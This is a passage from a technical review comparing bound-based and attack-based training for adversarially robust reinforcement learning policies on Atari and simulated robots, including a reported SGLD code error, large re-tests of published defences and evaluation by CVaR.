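The bound-based solver uses convex relaxation, a family of methods that includes CROWN. Zhang and colleagues chose CROWN-IBP because others had found training with plain IBP unstable. In Andam and colleagues' description of the PPO case, the solver finds an interval for each component of the mean and computes the penalty from the end farther from the clean value. For a DQN, the solver bounds the difference between two Q-values.

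The attack-based solver for DQN is PGD. For PPO, PGD would get stuck if it started from the clean observation. The penalty there is a squared distance of zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every step:

$$\delta_{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_k+\eta\nabla_\delta\mathcal{R}(s+\delta_k)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\xi_k\Big),\qquad\delta_0=0.$$

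Here $\xi_k$ is Gaussian noise, and a larger $\beta$ reduces it. The noise moves the search away from the flat starting point to points where the gradient is usable. Zhang and colleagues found ten steps sufficient. Training took much less than ten times as long, because simulation took most of the time in many of the tasks.

For PPO, squaring the distance magnifies the errors of both solvers. If the largest possible shift in a mean is 0.1, a bound of 0.2 makes the penalty four times its true value, and an attack that finds a shift of only 0.05 makes it a quarter of its true value. With the same $\kappa_{\text{reg}}$, the bound-based penalty would be sixteen times the attack-based one. Zhang and colleagues chose $\kappa_{\text{reg}}$ for PPO from six values between 0.003 and 1, a range wide enough to offset a difference of that size. The solver therefore affects both how strongly training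 restricts the policy and which perturbations it guards against, even in this controlled comparison.

### Bounds did better on Atari

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of scores over 50 episodes. The test attack was 10-step PGD with a budget of 1/255, the same budget as in training.

| Game | PGD solver, clean | PGD solver, attacked | Bound solver, clean | Bound solver, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
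| Pong | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 | 21.0 ± 0.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 ± 0.4 | 23.7 ± 2.3 | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 30.0 ± 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 ± 15 | 1,006 ± 226 | 1,235 ± 10 | 1,232 ± 16 |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 ± 3,845 | 20,402 ± 7,551 | 44,638 ± 7,367 | 44,732 ± 8,060 |

Under attack, the bound-trained policies scored higher than the PGD-trained ones in three games and tied in Pong. Their lead was nearly three standard deviations in Freeway and about three in RoadRunner. In BankHeist it was only one standard deviation of the PGD-trained policy's score, but an average over 50 episodes varies much less than a single episode, so this difference is also unlikely to be chance. If anything, the test should have favoured the PGD-trained policies, because they had trained on the same kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues also ran 50-step PGD on the bound-trained policies, which did not lower the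 policies' scores further.

Without an attack, the order changes in Freeway, where the PGD-trained policy scored 3.9 points more than the bound-trained one. That difference is well outside the spread, so training with the bound seems to have made the policy somewhat worse at the game. In RoadRunner, the PGD-trained policy scored more than 10,000 points lower even on clean observations. In BankHeist, the clean scores differ by less than 1%.

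The standard deviations measure variation across episodes played by the same policy. They don't measure variation across training runs, because the table has only one policy for each solver and game. The Atari results are therefore strong evidence that these bound-trained policies were more robust, but weaker evidence that the bound solver usually produces more robust policies.

The solvers differ far more in how many of the trained policies' actions can be certified. Convex relaxation certified every action of the bound-trained policies in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. It certified none of the PGD-trained policies' actions in any game, even in Pong, where the attack never made the policy lose a point.

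How training uses an attack mattered even more than the choice of solver. Zhang and colleagues also tested an older defence that attacks half of the frames during play. Under PGD attack, those policies scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, 9 in BankHeist and 14 in RoadRunner. The PGD-trained policies in the table did much better in every game, although they were also trained using only an attack.

### No consistent winner on simulated robots

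For robots, the attack-based solver was SGLD. Zhang and colleagues tested every policy with five attacks, and the table gives each policy's lowest average return across the five. One attack used random perturbations, and another used a value function from training. The maximal action difference attack searched for the largest change in the policy's output, which the regulariser penalises. The robust Sarsa attack learned a new Q-function for the finished policy, then searched for perturbations that led to low-value actions. The fifth attack combined the maximal action difference and robust Sarsa attacks.

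| Algorithm and task | Ordinary training, attacked | SGLD solver, clean | SGLD solver, attacked | Bound solver, clean | Bound solver, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 734 | 3,523 ± 329 | 1,403 ± 55 | 3,704 ± 2 | 1,224 ± 48 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 914 | 4,912 ± 189 | 2,468 ± 1,205 | 4,487 ± 61 | 2,076 ± 667 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 884 | 6,624 ± 26 | 6,074 ± 1,108 | 6,401 ± 157 | 4,690 ± 1,245 |
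| DDPG, Ant | 142 | 2,186 ± 534 | 2,007 ± 686 | 2,254 ± 430 | 1,820 ± 635 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 606 | 3,068 ± 223 | 1,609 ± 676 | 3,128 ± 453 | 1,202 ± 402 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 92 | 1,000 ± 0 | 423 ± 281 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −27.9 | −5.4 ± 1.7 | −12.1 ± 4.6 | −5.2 ± 2.1 | −12.4 ± 3.8 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 790 | 3,318 ± 680 | 1,210 ± 979 | 4,540 ± 1,562 | 1,986 ± 1,993 |

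SGLD did better than the bound under attack in all three PPO tasks and in three of the five DDPG tasks. But the difference exceeded the larger of the two standard deviations in only three of these eight comparisons. SGLD was ahead in two of them, Hopper and Humanoid with PPO, and the bound was ahead in the third, Inverted Pendulum with DDPG. In Walker2d, the leader depended on the learning algorithm, with SGLD ahead for PPO and the bound ahead for DDPG.

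Humanoid has 376 sensor readings, and bounds over so many inputs may be loose enough to restrict the policy unnecessarily, which would explain SGLD's large lead there. However, the bound-trained policy's clean return was only 3% lower than the SGLD-trained policy's and above ordinary PPO's 5,271, so it had not lost much ability to walk.

The DDPG rows are more representative than the Atari results because each shows the policy with the median attacked return of 11 training runs. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues trained each version at least 15 times per robot, and the medians and quartiles under attack were higher with the regulariser than without it. These repeated runs are good evidence that the regulariser helps. The small differences between solvers are harder to trust because the standard deviations in the table again measure variation across episodes rather than training runs.

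The regulariser measures how far the action moves but not whether the new action is worse, so a small change can still greatly reduce the return if the attacker chooses its direction well. Both solvers have this weakness. The bound-trained Hopper policy, for example, had a return of 3,443 under the maximal action difference attack but only 1,236 under the robust Sarsa attack.

### An error in the SGLD code

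The code behind the robot results may not have done what the paper describes. Andam and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the original implementation of SGLD scaled the noise incorrectly. Training raises the budget gradually from near zero, and the error makes the search take very small steps while the budget is small. SGLD then behaves almost like plain gradient ascent, which cannot leave the clean observation because the gradient there is zero.

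If they are right, the attack-based penalty was close to zero early in training even for fragile policies, so their training at that stage was close to ordinary PPO or DDPG. The bound-trained policies would already have faced a meaningful penalty.

This makes the bound's wins on robots less convincing, because a working attack solver might have matched it in Inverted Pendulum or Walker2d. SGLD's wins are harder to interpret, because a corrected version might have won by more, or the weak early penalty might have helped by giving the policy time to learn to walk first. BARPO's results make the second possibility plausible, since a deliberately weaker adversary there produced policies with higher worst-case returns. The robot comparison therefore cannot show whether a good attack solver is better than a bound. The Atari results do not have this problem, because the attack solver there was PGD.

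Andam and colleagues offer some evidence that SGLD is a poor solver. While training a policy with convex relaxation, they also estimated the maximum with ten steps of SGLD and found a huge gap between the bound and the estimate. The gap alone proves little, because the bound could be much too high. But they also tried an attack called power iteration, which takes a tiny step from the clean observation in a random direction, computes the gradient there, and then moves the full budget from the clean observation in the direction the gradient indicates. One step of power iteration gave a higher estimate than ten steps of SGLD. Every attack gives a lower bound on the maximum, so SGLD must have missed stronger perturbations. The comparison does not show how much of the shortfall came from the coding error.

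The error also affects later research. WocaR-RL's code builds on ATLA's, which builds on the regulariser's original code, and Andam and colleagues say that every codebase derived from the original inherited the faulty SGLD. A later paper that used the SGLD version as a baseline, or as part of a larger method, may have tested a weaker solver than the one it describes. Retraining with the corrected code would show how much this matters, but Andam and colleagues seem to have used convex relaxation instead of SGLD in their own tests of the regulariser.

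### The largest error instead of the average

Both solvers look for the worst perturbation of each observation, but the regulariser then sums the results over visited states. This sum can be small even if the policy is very fragile in a few states. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that this kind of averaging is why ordinary training produces fragile policies.

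Their argument for Q-networks concerns the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and the value that the reward and the next state imply for it. Write $e(s,a)$ for this gap and measure its overall size with a $p$-norm:

$$\|e\|_p=\big(\text{average of }|e(s,a)|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose the gap is 10 in one state out of 1,000 and zero in the others. With $p=1$, the overall error is 0.01, so the network looks almost perfect. With $p=2$, it is about 0.32. As $p$ grows towards infinity, the norm approaches the largest error, which is 10. An attacker who can make other states look like the bad one can exploit that error repeatedly. Li and colleagues conclude that a network needs a small infinity-error to be robust, whereas conventional Q-learning in effect minimises the error for $p=1$. They make the same argument about the divergence between action probabilities for policies trained with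 methods such as PPO. They call the general quantity the infinity measurement error.

This theory and the argument behind BARPO both assume that perturbations never change which action is best. Under that assumption, a policy can be robust without losing any clean reward. The three-state example breaks the assumption because state 1 requires a different action from the other two. No policy is then best in every state under attack. Always taking the first action is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, while acting at random is worth 50 from every state. Li and colleagues argue that such exceptions are a negligible share of the states in complex tasks, but even a tiny share could matter if the policy has to pass through them.

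No training run can check every state for the largest error, so Li and colleagues' methods, CAR-DQN and CAR-PPO, train on substitutes. A 2024 conference version of the work covered only Q-learning, and the 2025 paper added PPO and simulated robots. Li and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods, both with and without attacks.

Training with this changed objective still requires a choice between bounds and attacks. If training searches only perturbations around each visited observation, the largest Bellman error over those perturbations is a form of the worst-case loss, and training has to estimate it with either a bound or an attack.

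## Comparisons in simulated robot control

The experiments with the state-adversarial regulariser compared two solvers for the same penalty. Later studies of simulated robots mostly compare complete methods, each with its own loss and training procedure. Their results therefore depend on much more than the choice between bounds and attacks, but they are closer to what someone would get by using a published defence.

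The tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. An episode ends early if Hopper or Walker2d falls, whereas HalfCheetah can stumble and carry on. A Hopper or Walker2d policy can therefore lose nearly all of its return from one mistake.

### RADIAL and the regulariser in 2021

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the PPO version of RADIAL against SA-PPO, which is PPO with the state-adversarial regulariser. They computed the regulariser with convex relaxation, so both methods were bound-based. They trained every policy for about 4.1 million steps, roughly twice as long as Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for Walker2d and Hopper. The perturbation budget in training was 0.15 for HalfCheetah and 0.075 for Walker2d and Hopper. The table gives average returns under the maximal action difference attack.

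| Robot | Policy | Clean | 0.075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Ordinary PPO | 3,635 | 1,283 | 670 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper | Ordinary PPO | 2,741 | 1,524 | 970 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | Ordinary PPO | 5,566 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
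| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

RADIAL had the highest return on Walker2d and Hopper at every budget. On Walker2d, its lead over SA-PPO shrank from 1,475 on clean observations to 1,211 at the training budget, so it walked better but did not resist the attack better. On Hopper, its lead at the training budget was 87, less than the standard error of either average. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's return did not fall even at 0.15, where it was slightly higher than RADIAL's. Ordinary PPO beat both on HalfCheetah at 0.075.

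The attack was also weak. SA-PPO's return on Walker2d rose from 3,264 to 3,652 when the budget doubled, which could not happen if the attack found the worst perturbations. The attack searches for the same output changes that the regulariser penalises. Zhang and colleagues had already found that robust Sarsa, which learns a value function to find harmful actions, did far more damage to a bound-trained Hopper policy. The 2021 comparison therefore did not show how RADIAL's robot policies would perform against an attacker that learns.

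### Six defences against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues ran a much harder test in September 2026. They trained six defences with PPO for 2 million steps, using three random seeds and the same small network (two hidden layers of 64 units, no LSTM). Their stated rule was to test each method alone, whereas earlier studies had often added the state-adversarial regulariser to the other methods.

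They then used 2,328 learned attackers against each defence, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. Of these, 1,296 were PA-AD adversaries, which learn what action to force on the policy. Another 600 were SA-RL adversaries, which learn perturbations directly, as the adversary in ATLA does. The remaining 432 used robust Sarsa. Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes, and the whole evaluation took about 8,300 processor hours per robot.

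The table gives the clean return followed by the return under the most damaging attacker. The attack budgets were 0.15 for HalfCheetah, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. Training time is shown as a multiple of ordinary PPO's time on HalfCheetah.

| Method | Based on | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulariser | Bounds | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
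| RADIAL | Bounds | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0 |
| WocaR-RL | Bounds | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1 |
| Advis | Bounds | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4 |
| ATLA | Attacks | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | Attacks | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |

The regulariser counts as bound-based here because Andam and colleagues almost certainly solved it with convex relaxation. Their example training commands select that solver, and computing relaxations took more than a quarter of the regulariser's training time. The faulty SGLD code therefore did not affect this row.

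Advis, the paper's own method, had the highest worst-case return on all three robots. The ranking of the older methods varied by robot. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL and the regulariser had about twice the worst-case return of PA-ATLA and more than ten times that of ATLA. On Walker2d, PA-ATLA had three times the return of RADIAL and four times that of the regulariser. On Hopper, the regulariser was the best of the older methods, and ATLA and RADIAL scored within ten points of each other.

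Whether a method uses bounds or attacks is not enough to predict these results. WocaR-RL uses bounds to estimate the worst-case return of a whole episode, yet it finished last on every robot. Its clean returns did not predict this, since they were the highest on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. RADIAL lost less than 1% of its return on HalfCheetah, but its clean return there was the lowest of the six.

Andam and colleagues may have tested WocaR-RL without its weighted version of the state-adversarial regulariser. The full method and their pseudocode for it both include this term, but their rule of testing methods without the regulariser could have removed it. Their list of searched settings has one robustness coefficient for WocaR-RL, although its loss has two, and almost none of its training time went to relaxations. If the regulariser was missing, the last-place finishes are weak evidence about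 the complete method.

The bound-based methods had little advantage over ATLA in training time. RADIAL took 2.0 times as long as ordinary PPO and ATLA 2.1 times, because calculating bounds at every update took about as long as training a second agent. MuJoCo is fast, though, and ATLA spent twice as long as the regulariser collecting data. With a slow simulator or a real robot, those extra steps would take far longer. PA-ATLA also needs a gradient attack at every perturbed step, and collecting data took 62% of its training time.

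The figure of 1.4 for Advis comes from a run with batches similar in size to those of the other methods. In its normal set-up, Advis trained faster than ordinary PPO, but only because it used five parallel environments while PPO and the other defences used two.

### Why the ranking depends on the attacker

In the re-test, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return in ten of the 18 combinations of method and robot, SA-RL in seven, and PA-AD in only one. PA-AD nevertheless has a reputation as the strongest attack on these robots, and Liang and colleagues describe it that way.

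On Walker2d, the ranking of PA-ATLA and Advis depends on the attack. PA-ATLA scored 3,736 under PA-AD and 4,701 under SA-RL, while Advis scored 3,620 and 2,155. Under robust Sarsa, PA-ATLA fell to 1,624 and Advis scored 3,190. PA-ATLA would have ranked first by a wide margin in a study that used only adversaries trained by reinforcement learning. It trains against PA-AD, and it seems to have learned to resist that kind of attacker without fixing the weakness that robust Sarsa exploits. ATLA shows the same pattern on Hopper, scoring 1,452 under SA-RL, the kind of adversary it trained against, and 869 under robust Sarsa.

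An attacker's training settings matter as much as its type. Andam and colleagues tried 432 combinations of a PA-AD adversary's settings, such as its learning rates and exploration bonus, against each of the six defences. They picked out the most damaging 5% for each defence, about 22 combinations, and compared these sets using Jaccard similarity, the number of combinations that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarities were low, so the best settings against one defence were often poor against another.

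This makes it easy to overrate a defence. If a researcher tunes an attacker against an older method and reuses the settings on a new one, the new method may look more robust only because nobody tuned the attacker for it. Even fresh tuning can miss the strongest attack if the search is small. Andam and colleagues ran random searches with 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings for robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA. None found an attack as strong as the best one from the full grid, though larger searches came closer.

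When each policy is tested against many attackers, the mean is a poor summary of the results. In one comparison of five policies under 432 PA-AD attackers, the policy ranked first by both mean and median failed badly against some attackers, while a lower-ranked policy had no such failures.

The minimum return avoids this problem but depends on a single attacker. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that investors use for rare large losses, lies between the two. It is the average return over the most damaging share $\alpha$ of the attackers. If $G_{(1)}\le G_{(2)}\le\dots\le G_{(N)}$ are the returns under $N$ attackers, sorted from lowest to highest, then

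$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)},\qquad k=\alpha N,$$

with $k$ rounded to a whole number. At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and when $k=1$ it is the minimum.

Suppose 98 out of 100 attackers leave one policy with a return of 5,000 and the other two reduce it to 400. A second policy gets 2,200 under every attacker. At $\alpha=0.02$ the first policy's CVaR is 400, so the second policy is better. At $\alpha=0.05$ the first policy's CVaR also includes three of the 98 attackers and rises to 3,160, so the first policy is better.

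The same reversal happened on Walker2d. Advis was ahead of the regulariser for $\alpha$ up to 0.02 (about 47 of the 2,328 attackers), and the regulariser was ahead for larger values. The regulariser's minimum of 401, against 2,155 for Advis, thus reflects a small group of very effective attackers. A random sample of 30 attackers would have less than an even chance of including any of the most effective 2%. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis was ahead at every $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

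The appropriate value of $\alpha$ depends on the threat. A determined attacker with a copy of the policy can try thousands of settings in advance and use the best one, so the minimum is the relevant figure. A larger $\alpha$ is more appropriate when the attacker has little chance to tune the attack, or when occasional failures are tolerable.

Even two bound-based methods can switch ranks when the test changes. Under robust Sarsa on Walker2d, the regulariser scored 803 and RADIAL 543 at a budget of 0.05, but RADIAL scored higher at 0.075 (542 to 410) and at 0.1 (476 to 107). When Andam and colleagues trained with A3C instead of PPO, RADIAL scored 1,726 on Walker2d and the regulariser 714. On Swimmer, another robot they tried, the regulariser's worst return was 74 and RADIAL's was 56.

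### Spreads, seeds and training steps

Results in the re-test varied widely between episodes, which the averages don't show. On Walker2d, the regulariser's worst result was 401, with a standard deviation of 2,097. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and so can exclude a minority of successful episodes. If every episode were either an early fall worth about 400 or a full walk worth about 6,100, that standard deviation would mean that roughly one in six was a full walk, and the ordinary mean would be about 1,300. PA-ATLA's lead on Walker2d may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

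With 1,000 episodes per attack, chance differences between episodes have little effect on the averages. Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because two runs of the same method can produce very different policies. Three seeds are a small sample for measuring this variation. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies per method for their ATLA experiments, and Liang and colleagues trained 30. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL and the regulariser lead ATLA and PA-ATLA by so much that more seeds would probably not close the gap, but they might close the 83-point gap between Advis and RADIAL on the same robot.

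Tuning may also have favoured some methods. Andam and colleagues searched many settings for every defence, removed the weak candidates, and chose the final one by its results against the full set of attackers. This gave the older methods a fair chance, but they selected and tested the policies with the same attackers. A method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky result, and Advis had several choices that the others lacked, including which of its losses to use. It also trained on larger batches with higher learning rates. Its leads of 39% on Hopper and 33% on Walker2d are large, but Andam and colleagues invented Advis and used their own versions of all the competing methods. They have released the code, so others can repeat the test.

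The policies trained with ATLA and PA-ATLA apparently got the full 2 million steps. Sharing that limit equally with the adversary could have harmed them. The pseudocode counts the adversary's steps separately, and ATLA's optimisation phase took about twice as long as ordinary PPO's, as expected if both agents had trained for 2 million steps. A policy facing a constantly changing opponent may still need longer to learn than one facing a fixed penalty. Liang and colleagues ran ATLA for 2,441 rounds on these robots and ordinary PPO for 976. If the 2,441 rounds cover both agents, each got about 2.5 million steps, not much more than in the re-test.

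The limit affected at least one method. Andam and colleagues left out adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE), a 2025 defence that trains two extra networks, because it had not converged after 2 million steps. The limit may also have lowered RADIAL's clean return on Walker2d, which was 3,114, compared with 5,252 after 4.1 million steps in 2021.

The re-test also raised the perturbation budget slowly for every method, reaching full size only after three quarters of training, so the ATLA policies faced full-strength perturbations only for the last 500,000 steps. The original ATLA code had no such schedule. Andam and colleagues consider the schedule important for getting the policy to converge, but it leaves less time to train against the attacks used in the test.

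### Results from the methods' own inventors

In the re-test, ATLA's worst-case return on Hopper was close to the figure Zhang and colleagues reported for their policies without an LSTM, but its returns on Walker2d and HalfCheetah were a tenth and a sixth of the reported figures. The larger set of attackers probably accounts for some of the drop. The new code, the budget schedule and the smaller number of seeds could also have contributed.

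WocaR-RL's results changed even more in the re-test. Liang and colleagues had reported a worst-case return on Walker2d 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, with about half the training steps and half the time. In the re-test, WocaR-RL's worst-case return was 185 and PA-ATLA's was 1,624. Liang and colleagues had tested carefully, training 100 adversaries for each attack based on reinforcement learning and reporting a policy of middling performance from 30 runs. But their WocaR-RL policies had an LSTM, and memory had helped other defences. Their claim about time was closer to the re-test result, in which WocaR-RL took 46% less time than PA-ATLA.

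They also noticed that their PA-ATLA policy for Walker2d had learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL policy lowered its body. They thought the hopping might be a sign of overfitting to one kind of attacker. PA-ATLA's drop from 3,736 under PA-AD to 1,624 under robust Sarsa is consistent with this, although nobody has shown that hopping caused the drop.

The methods rank in yet another order in the 2025 paper that introduced CAR-PPO, which concentrates training on the largest errors. Li and colleagues trained 17 policies with each method and reported the one with median performance. The table gives clean returns, followed by the lowest return under six attacks. On the first three robots, RADIAL trained for 4 million steps and the other methods for 2 million. On Ant, every method trained for 10 million.

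| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO with PGD | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

WocaR-PPO was the best of the three older methods on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but a year later those were the two robots on which it did worst relative to the others. RADIAL's worst return on HalfCheetah was 1,327 here and 4,028 in the re-test, even though the re-test used far more attackers. The two studies must have tested very different policies. Andam and colleagues tuned RADIAL's settings for each robot, used a newer version of the simulated tasks, and seem to have added its loss to the full PPO loss instead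 of taking a weighted average of the two. RADIAL's clean return on Walker2d was low in both studies, despite the extra training steps in 2025, so the 5,252 it reached in 2021 may have come from an unusually good run.

CAR-PPO is attack-based, and it beat the bound-based methods on every robot. Li and colleagues also ran it with SGLD instead of PGD as the solver, which gave a better result on Hopper (1,990) and worse ones on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Like Advis, CAR-PPO won in a test that its inventors designed. Its results also depend heavily on one setting, which controls how much extra weight training gives to the observations with the largest errors. On Walker2d with PGD, setting it to 10, 100 and 1,000 gave worst-case returns of 1,098, 4,303 and 1,362, and the table shows the best of these. With either of the other two values, CAR-PPO would have been only slightly ahead of WocaR-PPO.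 Andam and colleagues did not include CAR-PPO in their re-test, so nobody has compared the winners of the two studies under the same attackers.

In the work that led to BARPO, Li and colleagues trained policies against the strongest adversary. Ordinary PPO has the same returns under every attack in that study and in the CAR-PPO paper, so the two sets of results very probably come from the same tests. Training against the strongest adversary gave a higher worst-case return than SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR-PPO on Walker2d, but a lower one than all three on HalfCheetah and Ant. PA-ATLA showed a similar pattern in the re-test, doing better than the older bound-based methods on Walker2d but much worse than RADIAL and the regulariser on HalfCheetah. ATLA did poorly on both robots, so the pattern does not hold for every method that trains under attack.

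## Combining the two in policy learning

Training can use bounds and attacks one after the other or together in the same update. The sequential approach is appealing because bound-based training tends to fail at large perturbation budgets, where attacks can still find harmful perturbations for the policy to learn from. Wu and Vorobeychik tried this approach on their four Atari games and obtained a hybrid policy in two, BankHeist and RoadRunner.

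### From bounds to attacks

The hybrid starts from a DQN already trained with RADIAL at a budget of 1/255. A curriculum then raises the budget by 1/255 in each phase of 4.5 million training frames. At first the loss contains RADIAL's overlap penalty. When a larger budget makes the policy's performance collapse, training returns to the best policy so far and replaces the penalty with the attack-based loss.

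Wu and Vorobeychik switched to the attack stage after a budget of 13/255 in BankHeist and 12/255 in RoadRunner. The target in both games was 15/255, so the attack stage covered only two budgets in BankHeist and three in RoadRunner. They trained three times at each of these budgets in BankHeist and kept the best result, but trained only once at each in RoadRunner. They also lowered the learning rate in RoadRunner to $1.25\times10^{-7}$, a thousandth of the usual value, because the clean score dropped sharply at the usual rate.

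The table gives average scores over 20 episodes under the most damaging of four attacks at each budget. One attack-based curriculum trains at every budget, and the other skips budgets that the policy already resists. Each row shows the median of three runs, except for the hybrid rows, which each show a single run.

| Game | Training | Clean | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Attacks, every budget | 1,285.5 | 1,143.5 | 988.5 | 250.5 |
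| | Attacks, skipping budgets | 1,307.5 | 1,095.5 | 664.0 | 586.5 |
| | Bounds | 1,225.5 | 1,225.5 | 1,223.5 | 228.5 |
| | Bounds, then attacks | 1,215.0 | 1,093.0 | 1,010.5 | 961.5 |
| RoadRunner | Attacks, every budget | 45,815 | 31,305 | 11,405 | 6,335 |
| | Attacks, skipping budgets | 44,275 | 40,060 | 15,785 | 1,195 |
| | Bounds | 41,045 | 37,865 | 37,865 | 6,350 |
| | Bounds, then attacks | 42,490 | 42,490 | 37,665 | 25,325 |

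In BankHeist, the hybrid policy scored four times as high at 15/255 as the policy trained with bounds alone, and well above the policies from either attack-based curriculum. But the bound-trained policy lost almost nothing up to 10/255, while the hybrid lost 10% of its clean score at 5/255 and 17% at 10/255. Someone who expects attacks no larger than 10/255 would do better to stop after the bound stage.

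The hybrid had no such drawback on RoadRunner. It scored slightly higher than bounds alone at 5/255, about the same at 10/255 and four times as high at 15/255. The reason may be the attack stage's tiny learning rate, which changes the bound-trained network very little in each update. On BankHeist, the attack stage ran at the full rate and seems to have undone some of the bound stage's gains.

### Which attacks the second stage stopped

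The table lists the scores at 15/255 by attack, for the bound-trained policy at the start of the attack stage and for the finished hybrid. FGSM starts from a random point here, and the last column gives the lower score from two versions that try 1,000 starting points for every observation.

| Game | Policy | 30-step PGD | FGSM, one start | FGSM, 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Bounds | 931.0 | 1,043.5 | 228.5 |
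| | Bounds, then attacks | 961.5 | 1,190.5 | 1,166.0 |
| RoadRunner | Bounds | 41,045 | 12,120 | 6,350 |
| | Bounds, then attacks | 42,490 | 44,115 | 25,325 |

BankHeist's score under PGD barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came against one-step attacks from many starting points, and the second stage had trained on one-step attacks from random starting points. The gain is still real, because the finished policy is also robust to PGD. PGD is now the attack that hurts it most, as is usual for attack-trained policies, so the policy's gradients probably do lead to harmful perturbations.

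The RoadRunner score of 25,325 is harder to trust. At all three PGD budgets, the hybrid had exactly the same average score and standard error as with no attack, so PGD apparently never changed an action. The policy seems to have kept the obfuscated gradients of the network it started from. Only attacks of the kind it had trained on worked against it.

The PGD attack was also crude. Wu and Vorobeychik used a step of 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is about 25/255. In a test at 10/255, a pixel's permitted range is only 20/255 wide, so each step with a usable gradient sends the pixel to one end of it. At 15/255, a step still covers 85% of the range. The attack therefore mostly tests images whose pixels are at the ends of their ranges, while one-step training tends to miss perturbations between those ends. None of the four attacks combined small steps with many starting points, and none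 used an adversary that learns from the game's rewards. Either kind of attack could reduce the RoadRunner score further.

### Mixing or more training?

The hybrids took fewer training runs than the attack-based curriculum that visits every budget, which suggests that their gains did not come simply from longer training. They took 24 runs against 60 in BankHeist and 20 against 36 in RoadRunner, at roughly 12 hours per run on one graphics card. The curriculum that skips budgets took 38 to 44 runs in BankHeist and 18 to 22 in RoadRunner.

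The hybrids had six more runs than bounds alone in BankHeist and three more in RoadRunner, but bound-based training seems to have had its own chance to continue. Its rule was to retry a failed phase up to three times and to stop after two failed phases in a row. In RoadRunner, one run for each budget from 2/255 to 12/255 makes 11, and three failed attempts at each of the next two budgets would bring the total to the 17 that Wu and Vorobeychik report. BankHeist's 18 runs fit the same pattern, with 12 successes and six failures. If this reading is right, the last six bound-based runs in RoadRunner failed, while three attack-based runs quadrupled the score at 15/255. More bound-based training would then probably not have produced the same gain.

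In RoadRunner, the learning rate is a more plausible explanation. The attack stage also failed at the usual rate and succeeded only at a thousandth of it. Wu and Vorobeychik kept RADIAL's settings for every bound-based run, so they never tried the bound-based loss at the lower rate. It might also have got past 12/255 without collapsing at that rate.

The training budgets also differed. The hybrids trained at 15/255, the largest budget tested, whereas the bound-trained policies came from training phases at 12/255 or 13/255. This difference may explain part of the hybrids' lead over the bound-trained policies at 15/255, but not their lead over the attack-based curricula, which scored much lower despite having the same target budget.

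Selection among runs probably didn't favour the hybrids. Each hybrid continued from the median bound-based run, not the best. On RoadRunner, the attack stage involved no selection. On BankHeist, it kept the best of three results at each budget, but the attack-based curricula had up to five to select from.

A bigger weakness is that there is only one hybrid run per game. In BankHeist, the six attack-based curriculum runs scored between 113 and 720 at a budget of 15/255, so another hybrid run might have scored well below the first one's 961.5. In RoadRunner, the best single-loss run scored 6,445 at the same budget, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to account for the hybrid's 25,325.

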